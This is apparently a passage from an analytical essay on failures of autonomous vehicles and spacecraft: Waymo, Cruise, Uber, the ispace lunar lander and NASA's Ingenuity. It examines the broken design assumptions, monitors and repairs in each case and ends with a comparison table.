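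Thirteen cars entered closures in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and eleven did so in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The problem remained after the June repair, but these counts do not show whether it became rarer, because Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring and its fleet grew afterwards. A proper comparison would need the number of closures the cars encountered, including those they avoided.

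The thirteen spring entries were also clustered on three days, probably because cars with the same software met the same closures. For the same reason, ten cars correctly avoiding the same closure is closer to one independent success than to ten. A busy fleet on the same few roads would therefore be slow to collect the roughly 3,000 independent successes needed to support a limit of one entry per 1,000 closures.

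On 6 November, a Waymo car tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles during a traffic break, in which police hold back all lanes of traffic. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it. The incident showed a limit of the June repair, which had improved the response to emergency vehicles only when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone. The DMV treated the traffic break and the construction closure as different kinds of incident. Overtaking a slower vehicle is usually fine on a freeway, but not when that vehicle is a patrol car holding back traffic.

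Waymo took its driverless cars off freeways in every market, although California's order applied only within the state. This is a sound interim response because it shrinks the operational design domain to conditions that the company still trusts. It does not fix how the cars handle closed lanes, and Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo was still working on that. Before it lifts the ban, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

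### Waymo's account and its overall record

Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter, but the DMV described them as "recurring incursions" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The DMV's description fits the evidence better because many of the episodes involved the same situation and the same software.

The company also points to its overall record, reporting 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the miles its cars have driven without a human driver. Waymo's researchers set out the method in a 2025 study of 56.7 million such miles. They counted crashes regardless of fault, divided the total by the miles driven, and compared the result with human crash rates in the same cities. They adjusted the human rates to match the areas where Waymo drives and, for some types of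 crash, to account for crashes not reported to the police.

This is much better than comparing robotaxis in a few sunny cities with all American drivers, and the difference is too large to dismiss. But it does not address the DMV's concern. The 2025 study covered only surface streets, so it provides no evidence about freeways. A count of crashes also leaves out cases where a robotaxi enters a closed lane and nobody gets hurt.

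Even a count that included freeways could hide the problem. Suppose one mile in 10,000 passes through a freeway closure, and a car is 100 times as likely to crash there as elsewhere. The overall crash rate would be only about 1% higher than if closures were as safe as other roads, so a car can be safer than a human driver on average and still be dangerous to road workers.

### Moving off too soon

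Waymo's other November recall concerned manual traffic control, where a police officer or other emergency worker directs vehicles by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily obstructed the officer, according to Claims Journal. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. Waymo completed a software update for the defect on 6 November, before filing the recall.

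The car most likely treated losing sight of the signal as the end of the instruction. If so, the check used too little of the past. An empty patch of road looks the same whether an officer has just raised a hand or nobody has been there all day. A monitor that receives only the current image cannot distinguish the two cases, just as one that receives only height and speed cannot detect a payload. Storing the officer's signal would help, but the car would then need a rule for when an old instruction expires.

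School buses caused a similar problem. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo acknowledged that its cars would stop or begin to stop, then proceed before the bus had switched off its lights or retracted its stop arm. The cars had recognised the bus but misjudged when the danger was over.

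Waymo had already updated the software when it filed that recall in December 2025. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into nearly 3,000 cars to find out whether the update had failed. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy. This doesn't show that the rate rose, because the fleet and its mileage also changed, but it supports the cautious practice of assuming a fix changed nothing until there is evidence that it did.

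### A fallback that moved the car

A collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 ended most of the robotaxi service run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. A car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

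The engineering firm Exponent investigated the crash for Cruise's lawyers and published its findings in January 2024. It found that the car had misclassified the impact as a side collision. Pulling over is sensible after some minor collisions, because a car that stops in a traffic lane can cause a second crash, but with a person under the car, the only safe action was to stay still. Cruise's perception system used machine learning, but public accounts do not establish whether the part that classified the collision also used it.

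In this rare case, another vehicle hit a pedestrian, who then reached the Cruise car from the side and ended up beneath it. Cruise's check assumed that the car could identify the type of collision well enough to choose a response. The error was serious because the car acted on an uncertain classification as if it were certain. If the check had required the car to account for everyone who had been near it, failing to locate the pedestrian would have been a reason not to move.

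Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed the software so that a car would remain stationary after a crash like this one. It estimated that, without the change, a collision with a similar risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Few road tests are long enough to find such a rare event. Whether the repair removed the assumption depends on how the new software treats a collision that it can't classify. Service experience is of little help in judging this, because General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

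### Waiting to avoid a false alarm

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then changed its classification of her several times, between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object.

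Each time the software reclassified an object, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. Those positions would have shown that Herzberg was moving steadily across the road. The design also did not account for pedestrians crossing the road away from a crossing. The classifier was learned, but the handling of old positions and the treatment of pedestrians were design choices.

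The system detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 19 metres per second and was roughly 22 metres from Herzberg. It then delayed hard braking for one second, because Uber's engineers were worried about false alarms and wanted to give the system time to verify the hazard or the human operator time to act. Braking immediately at 7 metres per second squared would have cut the impact speed from the actual 39 mph to about 18 mph (8 metres per second).

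Two other protections were missing. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, and the operator was looking at a phone. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and operator supervision among the contributing factors. The one-second delay was safe only if an attentive person was ready to act during it.

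Uber removed the delay, kept the factory braking system switched on, and changed the software to consider pedestrians who cross the road away from a crossing and to keep an object's history when its label changed. The last change is the most general because it would also help with a person pushing a wheelchair or a shopping trolley, whatever label the classifier chose. Adding crossing elsewhere to the list of possible pedestrian behaviours covers only one more case.

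A collision with a pedestrian can happen without any change in conditions. On 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car struck a nine-year-old who was crossing between junctions in a school zone in Santa Monica. The NTSB records clear weather, a dry road and daylight, with a queue of five vehicles in the opposite lane. Robotaxi makers should expect children near a school in the morning. There is no official finding on the cause, so it is too early to attribute this crash to a broken assumption. An investigator would want to know when the child first became visible and whether the car's speed left enough room to stop.

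### A true reading that the lander rejected

The Japanese company ispace lost its first Moon lander in April 2023 because a check designed to catch a faulty sensor discarded a correct measurement. According to the company's investigation, the lander compared the altitude from its sensor with its own estimate. If the gap was too large, the software treated the sensor as faulty and used the estimate instead.

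As the lander flew over the rim of a crater, the ground beneath it dropped by about 3 kilometres. The measured altitude jumped, and the software rejected the new reading. The lander kept descending until its estimated altitude reached zero, but it was still about 5 kilometres above the surface. It continued to descend slowly until it ran out of fuel, and then fell.

This limit is a bound on disturbances. The designers had chosen how far the measurement could differ from the estimate before the sensor was judged faulty, and the terrain produced a larger difference. A single reading isn't enough to tell a broken sensor from a cliff. Later readings might be, because after a real drop in the ground they stay consistent with the lander's descent, although some sensor faults can produce the same pattern.

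ispace had changed the landing site after completing its critical design review in February 2021, and it found that its simulations did not adequately cover the terrain on the new route. The check had passed tests that no longer represented the flight. ispace's explanation did not involve any learned component.

For its next mission, ispace changed the software and simulated a wider range of terrain. Simulating more landing sites makes another surprise less likely, but the software must still determine when a surprising measurement is true. The second lander crashed in June 2025, but ispace traced that failure to the lander's laser rangefinder, so the crash is not evidence that the software and simulation changes failed.

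### Flying over featureless sand

NASA built the helicopter Ingenuity for up to five test flights on Mars, and it flew 72 times. It had no satellite navigation. Conventional software worked out how fast the helicopter was moving by tracking visible features, such as pebbles, in images from a camera pointed at the ground.

On 18 January 2024, Ingenuity flew over an area of smooth sand ripples. NASA's investigation, published in December 2024, found that about 20 seconds into the flight the software could no longer find enough features to track. Investigators concluded that navigation errors most likely left the helicopter moving sideways too fast when it landed. It hit the slope of a ripple, pitched and rolled, and its rotor blades snapped. The investigators could not inspect the wreck, so they reconstructed the landing from photographs and limited flight data.

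Engineers designed Ingenuity's navigation for flat ground with plenty of texture. Dozens of successful flights over such ground added little evidence about smooth sand, so a proven-in-use argument that counted every flight equally would have overstated the navigation's reliability there. The second-to-last flight had also ended early over the same difficult terrain, leaving little flight data from the most relevant conditions.

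The fallback also had a basic weakness. Landing is the natural response for a helicopter in trouble, but landing safely requires knowing its sideways speed, which the navigation system had lost. A monitor that counted tracked features could have raised an alarm, but it would not have given Ingenuity a better way to land. A second source of speed information, such as a radar, would address the dependence on feature tracking, but it would add weight and use power that a small Mars helicopter can hardly spare.

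### The cases compared

| Case | Learned components | Changed condition | Assumption broken | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, flooded lane, 2026 | Yes in the driving system; role in the failure not public | Deep water on a faster road | Slowing down is a sufficient response | Interim: tighter weather limits and updated maps |
| Waymo, closed freeway lanes, 2026 | Yes in the driving system; role in the failure not public | Signs and cones close a lane that is normally open | The car can recognise a closure and will give it enough priority | June: better recognition, new priorities and lower speed. November: no driverless freeway trips until a further remedy is ready |
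| Waymo, police hand signals, 2026 | Yes in the driving system; role in the failure not public | Something obstructs the officer | Probably that an instruction ends when the signal is out of view | Software update |
| Waymo, school buses, 2025–2026 | Yes in the driving system; role in the failure not public | A bus keeps its signals on after the car has stopped | The car can tell when it is safe to proceed | Software update, now under federal review |
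| Cruise, San Francisco, 2023 | Yes in perception; not public for the collision check | A pedestrian is under the car after an impact | The car can identify the type of collision, so pulling over is safe | Stay stationary after similar collisions |
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | Yes in object classification; no for the braking delay | A person with a bicycle crosses away from a crossing | Pedestrians use crossings, and an attentive operator covers the delay | No delay, factory braking on, object history kept |
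| ispace, Moon, 2023 | None in the company's explanation | A new route crosses a 3-kilometre drop | A large jump in altitude means a faulty sensor | New software and simulations of more terrain |
| Ingenuity, Mars, 2024 | None in NASA's explanation | Smooth sand with few visible features | The ground has enough texture to measure speed | None possible for the damaged helicopter |
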